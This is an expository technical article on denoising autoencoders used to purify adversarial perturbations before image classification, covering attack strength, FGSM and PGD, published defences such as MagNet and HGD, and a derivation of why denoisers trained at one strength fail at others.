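# Denoising autoencoders as a defence against adversarial perturbations, and why they fail when the attack strength changes

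## Adversarial perturbations, their strength, and the idea of cleaning the input

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) is a neural network that takes a corrupted copy of an input and outputs an estimate of the original. Since 2014 researchers have placed such networks in front of image classifiers as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker computes to make a model give a wrong answer. They hope the autoencoder will remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. However, the autoencoder is trained on perturbations of a particular size, and it often works much less well when the attacker uses a smaller or larger one.

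Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tested, they found a barely visible change to the image that made the network misclassify it. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so an attack can succeed without access to the target model.

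### Measuring the strength of a perturbation

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If x is the clean, unaltered input and δ is the perturbation, the attacked input is x + δ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x + δ as a valid adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from x is at most ε. This limit, ε, is the perturbation strength. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer.

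Two distances come up constantly. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

For images, ε usually refers to the ℓ∞ norm, so it caps the change to each pixel value separately. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allowed the attacker to change each number by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale in which image files store colour. After scaling, that is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is about 3% of the range. If every number moves by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. A perturbation that changes just one number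 by 8/255 has the same ℓ∞ size but an ℓ2 length of only 0.031. Because the two ℓ2 lengths differ by a factor of about 55, a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm limit. They can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against a small ℓ∞ change will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attack too.

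### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The usual starting point is the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which to push each pixel value so as to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

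x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack raises or lowers each colour channel of every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss more. On a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the perturbation therefore has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, the maximum for that ε, unless some values are clipped to stay within the permitted range.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the harm done by such small changes by the number of input dimensions. A purely linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, changing each of the d input values by ε, with signs that match the weights, shifts the total by ε · m · d. For the CIFAR-10 image, where ε is about 0.031 and d is 3,072, the shift is about 96m, whereas changing one pixel value alone would contribute about 0.031m. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues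 argue that they are close enough to linear for the small changes to add up in the same way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips every value to within ε of the clean input. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14, but the projection limits the change to 8. PGD finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM within the same limit. A network they had trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of FGSM examples correctly and 45.8% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack, both at ε = 8/255. They also found that a network trained on FGSM examples at large ε can overfit to them and have no resistance to PGD. Reported results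 should therefore state both the attack and its ε, because a defence that learned from one attack may fail against another of the same strength.

A reasonable attack strength also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 value, and FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The larger ε is reasonable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. There is a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

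### Why random noise is a different thing

Denoisers are usually trained on Gaussian noise, but the noise level σ is not equivalent to a perturbation strength ε. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random amount added independently to each of the d input values. The squared changes average σ² each and add up to about dσ², so the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of σ√d, which varies little between draws when d is large. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 8/255 (about 0.031), this length is 1.74, give or take 0.02, the same as that of the longest perturbation allowed at ε = 8/255. But Gaussian noise has no maximum, and about a third of the values in such a draw change by more than 8/255.

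The bigger difference is that Gaussian noise has a random direction, so its effects on a linear model mostly cancel. If all weights have magnitude m, noise with σ = 0.031 typically shifts the model's weighted sum by σ · m · √d, or about 1.74m. The adversarial perturbation of equal length shifts it by 96m because all its components push the sum the same way.

Experiments on MNIST show that small adversarial perturbations can do more damage than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with σ = 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Training on random noise also gives a classifier little protection against adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network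 on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without this training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

### Autoencoders and denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into something of the input's original size. The two are trained together, in the simplest version to reproduce the input. This would be pointless if the network could copy the input straight through, so designers commonly make the code much shorter than the input. For example, passing the 784 values of a 28-by-28 MNIST image through a layer of 128 forces the network to keep the regularities that digits share and drop much of the rest, including, one hopes, any adversarial perturbation.

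The denoising autoencoder instead prevents copying by corrupting the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a fixed share of the input values, chosen at random, to zero and trained the network to output the original image. Copying the corrupted input would not reproduce the original, so the code can even be longer than the input. The network has to fill in the missing values from what it has learned about how pixels depend on one another. The same method works with other kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian noise.

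Vincent and colleagues trained denoising autoencoders to learn good internal features for initialising deep networks, which were hard to train at the time. They corrupted inputs only while training the autoencoders, and afterwards kept the encoder for its features. They did not intend the method as a defence, and they wrote that their objective was fundamentally different from building a competitive denoiser. Other researchers had used autoencoders to remove noise as early as 1987.

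Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, kept the whole autoencoder and used its output. They attacked several MNIST classifiers until the error rate was close to 100%, then trained an autoencoder with a 128-value bottleneck to map the attacked images back to the originals. With the autoencoder in front, error rates on attacked test images fell to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the perturbations came from a different classifier than those in its training data. A DAE trained only on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 did almost as well, with error rates between 4.9% and 11.5%. Random noise had failed when used to train a classifier, but that task was different. The classifier only had to give the right label despite the noise, while the DAE had to produce the clean image.

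### The purifier in front of the classifier

A purifier is any module that processes an input to remove a perturbation before classification. The purifier g turns an input x, clean or attacked, into another image g(x) of the same size, and the classifier f labels that image, so the whole system outputs f(g(x)). This notation follows *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), where the purifiers are image-compression models. In recent work g is more often a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Denoisers can also go inside the classifier. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) inserted denoising autoencoders between the inner layers, where they expected unnatural inputs to be easier to recognise.

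An ideal purifier would give g(x + δ) = x. The residual perturbation is the difference between the actual output and the clean input, and it is rarely zero. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to local changes in the image and interprets these maps as showing that purification mostly weakens a perturbation by smoothing it and seldom restores the original response. Whether that is enough depends on which residual perturbations the classifier can tolerate. Evaluations therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy, the share on inputs attacked at a stated strength. Clean accuracy matters because a purifier processes every image and may damage those that were not attacked.

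The main alternative to cleaning the input is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples. This works, but it can lower accuracy on clean images. In the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a wide network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Generating a fresh attack for every training image is also slow. *NADD* (2026) reports that this is a particular obstacle on large datasets such as ImageNet, and that the resulting classifiers do poorly against attacks that were absent from training. A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged. As Räber and colleagues point out, the same preprocessing can therefore serve any classifier without retraining, which helps anyone who has bought a model or runs several. But a purifier that learns from attacked examples also learns from particular attacks, so it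 can also do poorly against attacks that were absent from its training.

### Two attackers and one question

How well a purifier works depends heavily on what the attacker takes into account. In a classifier-only attack, the attacker ignores g and computes the perturbation from the gradients of f alone. This is the "zero-knowledge adversary" of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of methods for detecting attacks. In a full-pipeline attack, the attacker also has g and computes the perturbation against f(g(x)). *PurSAMERE* (2026) describes a still stronger version for purifiers that use randomness, in which the attacker also has the random number generators. Other attacks fall between classifier-only and full-pipeline, such as those in which the attacker can run the purifier but cannot take gradients through it. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" can mislead here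 because they are used inconsistently. Räber and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker is unaware of the defence, even if the attack uses the classifier's gradients, while Lamb and colleagues use the word for an attacker who lacks the model and has only its training data.

Researchers still commonly test purifiers with attacks crafted against the classifier alone. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports one such test, which used AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, to reduce an undefended classifier to 0% robust accuracy, then passed the attacked images through each purifier without taking gradients through it. Carlini and colleagues rightly regard success against an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that implies nothing about a better-informed attacker. Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that a classifier with an autoencoder in front could fall to new attacks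 on the combination, and a purifier can fail in this way at exactly the attack strength it was built for. If a purifier fails even against an unaware attacker, no stronger test is needed to show that the defence is inadequate.

Strength mismatch is a separate failure, and an attacker can cause it without knowing anything about the purifier. The training strength is the ε of the examples used to train g, and the test strength is the ε of the attack later applied to its input. Only the attacker chooses the test strength, which is a single number in the FGSM formula, and the defender isn't told its value.

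*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) describes a defence that repairs features inside the classifier against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different images. When trained at one attack strength and tested at more than double that strength, the defence became less robust, but its robustness declined less than that of rival defences. The adversarially trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues did at least as well against weaker attacks as at the training strength, but on MNIST their accuracy dropped sharply soon above it. In both studies, the difficulty came from attacks stronger than those used in training. A purifier may also have difficulty with weaker attacks, because it has to output an image and a correction that suits a strong attack may be too large for a weak one. The question is whether a g trained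 at one ε still works when the attacker chooses a larger or smaller one.

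## How a denoising autoencoder is trained to undo an attack

The defender trains a denoising autoencoder on pairs of images, with an attacked image as the input and its clean original as the correct output. The defender makes the attacked images by running a standard attack on the classifier f. The classifier is already trained, and only the weights of the purifier g change.

### The training loop

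One round of training has five steps:

1. Take a batch of clean inputs x.
2. Attack the fixed classifier f at strength ε, for example with FGSM or PGD, to get x′ = x + δ.
3. Feed x′ to the purifier and compute g(x′).
4. Measure how far g(x′) is from x with a loss function.
5. Adjust the weights of g slightly so that the loss falls, then return to step 1 with another batch.

If the loss is the squared error, training looks for the weights of g that make

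‖g(x + δ) − x‖₂²

as small as possible on average over the training images and their attacks.

The attack strength ε is used only in step 2. The purifier g receives the image but not ε, so it has to infer the size of the perturbation from the pixels. If every attack in step 2 uses ε = 8/255, training does not teach g to handle perturbations of 2/255 or 16/255. The defender can also add clean pairs (x, x), where the input and the target are the same unattacked image. These act as attacks of strength zero and teach g to leave clean images unchanged.

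Because the classifier f does not change, the defender can compute all the attacks once, before training starts. Adversarial training doesn't allow this, because the classifier changes during training and old attacks stop working on it.

### The first experiment, on handwritten digits

The MNIST autoencoder of Gu and Rigazio followed this recipe, clean pairs included. It had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 values. Their attacks had no fixed ε, however. For each image they looked for a perturbation r that minimised

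c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l)

where l is the wrong label that the attacker wants and c sets how heavily the size of r counts. They used one value of c per classifier, chosen so that over 99% of the attacked images were misclassified. The size of the perturbation therefore varied from image to image, and they reported only its average.

They trained one autoencoder on attacks against each of four classifiers: two small fully connected networks, a network built on autoencoder features, and a convolutional network. They then tried every autoencoder on the attacks against every classifier. The error rates were as follows:

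| Classifier under attack | Autoencoder trained on attacks against N100-100-10 | … against N200-200-10 | … against AE400-10 | … against ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 (fully connected) | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| N200-200-10 (fully connected) | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| AE400-10 (autoencoder features) | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| ConvNet (convolutional) | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 2.6% |

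An autoencoder trained on attacks against one of the first three classifiers worked almost as well on attacks against the other two. Error rates were two to four times higher when the convolutional network was the source of only the training attacks or only the test attacks. Even the worst result in the table is far better than that of Gaussian blur, a fixed filter that Gu and Rigazio tried first, which left at least 43% of the attacked images misclassified. The autoencoders raised the error rate on clean images by only about a third of a percentage point at most.

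Their other autoencoder was trained on Gaussian noise alone. With σ = 0.5, its error rates on the same attacks were between 10.0% and 16.3%, about five or six percentage points higher than with σ = 0.1. This suggests that the size of the training corruption matters.

### Random noise, attacks, or no corruption at all

Random noise takes almost no computation to generate and requires no classifier. Adversarial examples take more computation, but they contain the patterns the purifier must remove. If they all come from one attack, g may overfit to it. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, describe this weakness in Defense-VAE, an earlier purifier that learned to turn attacked images into clean ones. When trained only on FGSM examples, it did much worse against an attack that was absent from training.

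Some defenders train the autoencoder on both randomly noised images and adversarial examples. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, trained an MNIST autoencoder with a 16-number bottleneck for 30 passes through images with random noise, then for two passes through adversarial examples. The autoencoder raised a classifier's accuracy on FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 from 23% to 84%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 98% to 95%. Goel does not report results from before the last two passes, so it is unclear how much the adversarial examples contributed.

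Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained an autoencoder without attacked images. They started from the common idea that natural images lie close to a manifold, a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. An autoencoder that learns to reproduce natural images should output images near this surface, so it should bring back an image that an attack has pushed slightly off it. They called this autoencoder the reformer. For MNIST they trained it on clean digits, and for CIFAR-10 they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.025. The networks were tiny, with three filters in most layers.

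Meng and Chen did not expect the reformer to cope with large perturbations. MagNet uses detectors for these, which reject an input if it differs too much from an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They set the threshold on clean images, so that each MNIST detector would reject at most 0.1% of them. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's output on the input with its output on the reconstruction.

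Meng and Chen counted an attack rejected by the detectors as a correct answer, so it is hard to tell from their results how well the reformer purifies images. MagNet scored 100.0% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.05, but the classifier was right on only 90.6% of clean images, so many of those successes must have been rejections. Against an iterative attack with a limited ℓ2 norm, MagNet scored 83.3% at a strength of 0.5 but only 76.3% at 0.25, probably because the weaker attack escaped detection more often. Meng and Chen saw a similar dip with another attack at medium perturbation sizes, where the reformer was already becoming less effective and the detectors were not yet sensitive enough.

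Meng and Chen themselves found that an attacker who takes the autoencoder into account can defeat MagNet, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon argued this in more detail. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still uses MagNet's reformer as the denoising autoencoder baseline for a new method.

### Redrawing the image or correcting it

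A bottleneck that suits a 784-value digit can badly distort a photograph. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, put a convolutional autoencoder with a bottleneck in front of Inception v3, a classifier for the thousand categories of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. They also measured the ℓ1 distance to the clean image, which adds up the absolute differences between pixel values. For images attacked at ε = 4/255, the autoencoder roughly doubled this distance, from 0.0177 to 0.0359 on their scale.

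Their remedy was a U-Net. Like an autoencoder, it shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, but extra connections carry the fine detail at each scale directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so that detail no longer has to fit through the bottleneck.

They also changed what the network outputs. Instead of a complete image, it outputs an estimate d(x′) of the perturbation, which the purifier then subtracts:

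g(x′) = x′ − d(x′)

This makes the task easier because the network doesn't have to learn to redraw every edge and texture. If it outputs zeros everywhere, it returns the input unchanged. With both changes, accuracy on clean images was 75.3%, only 1.4 points below the undefended classifier. Liao and colleagues introduced the two changes together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

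At ε = 16/255, the new purifier, a U-Net, reduced the distance from the clean images from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but it did not improve accuracy. Against attacks on the classifier at this strength, accuracy was 13.8% with the U-Net, slightly worse than the 14.4% with no purifier. The bottleneck autoencoder reached 36.7%, even though its outputs were more than twice as far from the clean images as the U-Net's.

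### Why a small residual perturbation still fools the classifier

To find out what had gone wrong, Liao and colleagues followed the perturbation through the classifier. Let fₗ(x) be the list of values that layer l of the classifier computes for the image x. For an attacked or purified image z, they computed the relative change at each layer:

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(z) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

They averaged this over 30 images attacked at ε = 16/255. After the U-Net purified the images, the change was small at the pixel level but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the change caused by the original attack and well above the change caused by random noise. They call this growth the error amplification effect.

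Liao and colleagues measured the perturbation that remained after the U-Net denoised an attack at ε = 16/255. It was about as large (0.0164) as an entire attack at ε = 4/255 (0.0177), which is enough to reduce the undefended classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. Size alone doesn't explain the harm, though, because the U-Net introduced an error almost as large (0.0150) on clean images and accuracy hardly suffered. The difference is the direction of the error. When Liao and colleagues plotted the U-Net's corrections against the true perturbations, they found that it removed only part of each one, so part of what remained was a weaker copy of the attack that still pointed in the direction that misleads the classifier.

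A loss on pixels treats these two kinds of error alike. Liao and colleagues therefore changed step 4 of the training loop. They passed both the purified image and the clean original through the fixed classifier and compared the results there, which gave what they call a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). The possible losses are:

- pixel loss: ‖g(x′) − x‖₁
- feature loss: ‖fₗ(g(x′)) − fₗ(x)‖₁, where l is the last convolutional layer
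- logit loss: the same formula, where l is the layer of raw class scores (logits) just before the classifier turns them into probabilities
- classification loss: L(g(x′), y), the classifier's ordinary loss for the correct label y

Only the last of these requires labelled images. In each case the gradient passes back through the classifier to the purifier, but training updates only the purifier.

The table gives accuracies on ImageNet. The "direct" attacks used Inception v3 itself, alone or together with two other networks, and the "transferred" attacks used a different classifier, Inception v4. None of these attacks took the purifier into account, and later attacks on the purifier and classifier together defeated HGD. Ensemble adversarial training, the comparison method, trains the classifier on attacks on several networks.

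| Defence | Clean | Direct, ε = 4/255 | Direct, ε = 16/255 | Transferred, ε = 4/255 | Transferred, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-Net, classification loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
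| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

All four U-Net rows use the same network. Computing the loss on logits instead of pixels raised accuracy from 13.8% to 69.2% against the strongest direct attacks and raised it slightly on clean images. The classification loss did best against direct attacks but worst of the three new losses on clean images and on transferred attacks at ε = 16/255, which may mean the network trained with it fitted the training attacks more closely.

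The new losses no longer require the output to look like the clean image. With the logit loss, the purified images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The purifier subtracted more than the attacker had added, and it made further changes that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. HGD therefore works partly by adding a helpful perturbation of its own.

A purifier trained with one classifier's loss could still protect a different classifier, with only a small drop in accuracy. A purifier trained with Inception v3 gave a ResNet, a different kind of network, 71.7% accuracy against direct attacks at ε = 16/255, compared with 72.9% for a purifier trained with the ResNet itself. The purifier also worked on unfamiliar subjects. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 of the ImageNet categories and tested it on the other 250, accuracy at the same attack strength was 65.7%,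 compared with 15.3% without a purifier.

More recent purifiers often mix these losses. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) trains a U-Net of about 10 million parameters on Gaussian noise n with the sum

1 − cos( h(g(x + n)), h(x) ) + λ‖g(x + n) − x‖

Here h is the network that extracts features, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The weight λ sets how much the pixel term contributes to the loss. The first term serves the same purpose as HGD's feature loss, although the corruption is random.

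*AMRM-Pure* (2026) fine-tunes a purifier with the classification loss and also changes step 2. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, then computes the attacks against the purifier and classifier together, so the training examples target the purifier's weaknesses. These attacks are specific to one purifier and may go out of date as fine-tuning changes its weights.

### The strengths in HGD's training set

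Liao and colleagues built their training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each category. They attacked every photograph in seven ways, four with FGSM and three with an iterative version of it that takes two, four or eight steps, which gave 210,000 attacked images. For each one they drew ε at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, on the 0-to-255 scale. HGD had therefore trained on attacks at ε = 4, ε = 16 and every whole number in between, so its good results at ε = 4 and ε = 16 don't measure how well it would handle a strength outside that range, such as ε = 24.

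The training data includes no clean pairs, and the weakest attack has ε = 1. Clean accuracy still fell by only half a point with the logit loss. Very weak attacks may have had the same effect as clean pairs, and the U-Net's design also helps, since it passes an image through unchanged when the correction is zero.

For Google Brain's 2017 competition, Liao and colleagues trained a denoiser with the feature loss on 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16. It came first among 107 teams. The competition score pools results across all the attacks other teams submitted, so it cannot show whether training at a single strength made the denoiser less effective against weaker attacks.

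### Autoencoder purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models are now the leading purifiers, according to *NADD*, but they need many passes through a large network for each image. Matsumura and colleagues say this is why they still work on autoencoders, which need a single pass and can run on small devices.

Not all recent designs use what HGD showed. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to protect YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. The autoencoder has a single convolutional layer with 32 filters, a step that halves the resolution, and a decoder of similar size. They trained it with a pixel loss on 18,135 clean photographs of vehicles. Because they added no noise, it is strictly speaking an ordinary autoencoder, and its training involved no particular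 attack strength.

Song and colleagues tested the autoencoder on 999 photographs to which they had added Perlin noise, a smooth texture from computer graphics. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects and places their boxes accurately. The noise lowered the score from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.170. Song and colleagues call this a 3.7% recovery because they divide the gain by the attacked score, but the autoencoder recovered only about 5% of what the noise had taken away. It recovered about 14% of the loss when a box needed to overlap the object only loosely to count as correct. Under a strict overlap standard, it lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160.

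Song and colleagues blame the autoencoder's loss of fine detail and suggest a U-Net and HGD's loss function as improvements. Their photographs were much larger than MNIST digits, so the result fits what Liao and colleagues had found with a bottleneck on ImageNet. But it is weak evidence about attacks in general, because the Perlin pattern does not come from the detector's gradients and Song and colleagues did not test FGSM or PGD. They also gave no score for clean photographs passed through the autoencoder, so it is unclear how much of the remaining drop in score came from the noise and how much from the autoencoder.

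The 2026 purifier of Matsumura and colleagues was tested against a proper gradient attack. It compresses each CIFAR-10 image into a code of 128 numbers and, like MagNet, combines purification with detection. During training, an extra loss term pulls the codes for each category towards a fixed centre, and the defence flags inputs whose codes lie too far from every centre. The autoencoder was trained only on clean images. The team then trained a classifier from scratch on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so that the classifier would be accustomed to their blur.

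In tests by Matsumura and colleagues, PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 0.03%. With the better of their two autoencoders, and a detector that flagged about 1% of clean images, the retrained classifier labelled 72.8% of the attacked images correctly. The detector caught only another 1.1%, so nearly all of this success came from purification. The defence's success rate fell to 0.2% when the attack took the autoencoder into account. Accuracy on clean images was 79.5%, about 15 points below that of the undefended classifier. The defender must also retrain the classifier, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of a purifier. Matsumura and colleagues tested only one ε, so their results don't show whether training without attacks makes a purifier less sensitive to attack strength.

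A defender who leaves attacks out of training may still have to choose what attack strength to assume. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a transformer-based denoiser for radio signals that maps an attacked signal directly towards the clean ones. This type of denoiser needs a start time, a number that sets how much corruption it assumes. The defence has no information about the attack, so it uses one value, chosen by experiment, for every signal.

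## Why a denoiser is tied to the strength it was trained on

Most denoisers have no start time to set, but they still work best at a particular amount of corruption. Training them to minimise squared error tunes them to the amount in their training pairs.

### The average of the possible originals

Many clean images could have produced a given corrupted image x′, but the denoiser g has to give a single output. Call this output c, and let m be the average of the possible originals, weighted by how probable each one is given x′. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

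E[ ‖c − x‖² | x′ ] = ‖c − m‖² + E[ ‖x − m‖² | x′ ]

The second part is the same whatever the denoiser outputs, so the error is smallest when c = m. Squared-error training therefore pushes g towards the conditional mean:

g(x′) = E[x | x′]

If a pixel's original value was 100 with probability 3/4 and 120 with probability 1/4, the best output is 105, even though the original was not 105.

Arponen, Herranen and Valpola (2017), in *On the exact relationship between the denoising function and the data distribution*, derive the same result and use Bayes' rule to write it as

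E[x | x′] = ∫ x · p(x′ | x) · p(x) dx / p(x′)

The term p(x) describes how common each clean image x is. The term p(x′ | x) is the probability that the corruption turns x into x′, and the defender sets it by choosing how to corrupt the training examples. Changing the training strength changes the weight given to each possible original, so the best output for the same x′ also changes.

FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so the possible original values of an attacked pixel depend on ε. Suppose an attacked pixel has the value 108 on the 0-to-255 scale. If ε was 8, the original value was 100 or 116. If ε was 2, it was 106 or 110. A denoiser trained only at ε = 8 has learned to output 100 or 116, or a value in between when neither is clearly more likely.

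Arponen and colleagues also point out that the best denoiser is undefined wherever p(x′) = 0. Inputs that never occur in training add nothing to the loss, so the loss doesn't determine what g should do with them. An image attacked at an unfamiliar ε may well be such an input. The network's output then depends on its architecture and how it extrapolates from other inputs.

Liao and colleagues used absolute error instead of squared error for their pixel loss, which favours the median of the possible originals over the mean. The median also depends on how the defender made the training examples, so using absolute error doesn't remove the problem.

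### Gaussian noise and the size of the correction

For Gaussian noise, the conditional mean has a simple form known as Tweedie's formula:

g(x′) = x′ + σ² ∇log p(x′)

Here p(x′) is the probability density of noisy images. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points towards more probable images. The denoiser moves the input in that direction, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes σ² as the size of the step.

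The formula follows from the shape of the Gaussian curve. Differentiating p(x′ | x) with respect to x′ gives

∇p(x′ | x) = −(x′ − x) · p(x′ | x) / σ²

which rearranges to

x · p(x′ | x) = x′ · p(x′ | x) + σ² ∇p(x′ | x)

Substituting this into the Bayes expression and integrating over x leaves x′ + σ² ∇p(x′)/p(x′). This is Tweedie's formula, which is exact for noise of any size. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) gives an earlier theorem about denoising autoencoders that uses the density of clean images instead and holds only as the noise becomes very small.

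Kim and Ye (2021), in *Noise2Score*, turn the formula into a two-step denoising method. A network estimates the score, and the formula then combines this estimate with σ². If σ² is set four times too small, the method makes only a quarter of the correction it should. An ordinary denoising autoencoder has no separate input for σ², because training has built the value into its weights. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) notes that each noise level needs its own denoiser, unless the network also receives the noise level as an input.

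The type of corruption matters as well as its size. For Poisson noise, which arises when a camera counts small numbers of photons, Kim and Ye give the estimate as approximately (x′ + ½) · exp(score), so the correction multiplies the input instead of adding to it. An adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian either, so Tweedie's formula does not apply to it directly, although the conditional mean still does.

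### An example with a single number

The effect of a mismatch is easiest to calculate when the "image" is one number. Let the clean signal x come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. Consider a denoiser that multiplies its input by a fixed gain a. If the noise level at test time is τ, the output is a(x + τn), where n is standard Gaussian noise, and the error is

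a(x + τn) − x = −(1 − a)x + aτn

Signal and noise are independent, so the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²τ²

The first term is the part of the signal that the denoiser wrongly removes, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting τ = σ and minimising over a gives the best gain for the training noise:

a = 1/(1 + σ²)

Tweedie's formula gives the same answer. The noisy values have variance 1 + σ², so their score is −x′/(1 + σ²), and adding σ² times the score to x′ gives x′/(1 + σ²). The score also depends on σ, so the correction is not proportional to σ². Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 quadruples σ² but raises the correction only from 20% to 50% of the input.

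A denoiser trained at σ = 0.5 has a gain of 0.8. Its errors at three test levels are:

| Test noise τ | Denoiser trained at σ = 0.5 | Best gain for this τ | No denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Without noise, the denoiser still shrinks the signal by a fifth, which is over-correction. At τ = 1 it should halve its input but again removes only a fifth, which is under-correction, though the result is still better than with no denoiser. Below τ = 1/3, the result is worse than with no denoiser, because shrinking the signal adds more error than shrinking the noise removes.

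*One Size Fits All* (Gnansambandam and Chan, 2020) uses the same kind of linear example to test a minimax method for choosing the mix of training noise levels. They write that a denoiser performs best at its training level and worse as the test level moves away from it. Judging by the table, it is more accurate to say that the gap between this denoiser and the best one for the noise actually present grows on both sides of the training level. The error itself is lower at τ = 0 than at τ = 0.5, since there is less noise to deal with.

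A real denoiser can in principle estimate the noise level from its input, because an image has thousands of values rather than the single number in this example. At a given σ, the noise in such an image has nearly the same ℓ2 length in every draw. A network could learn to measure that length, but training at a single noise level does not reward it for doing so.

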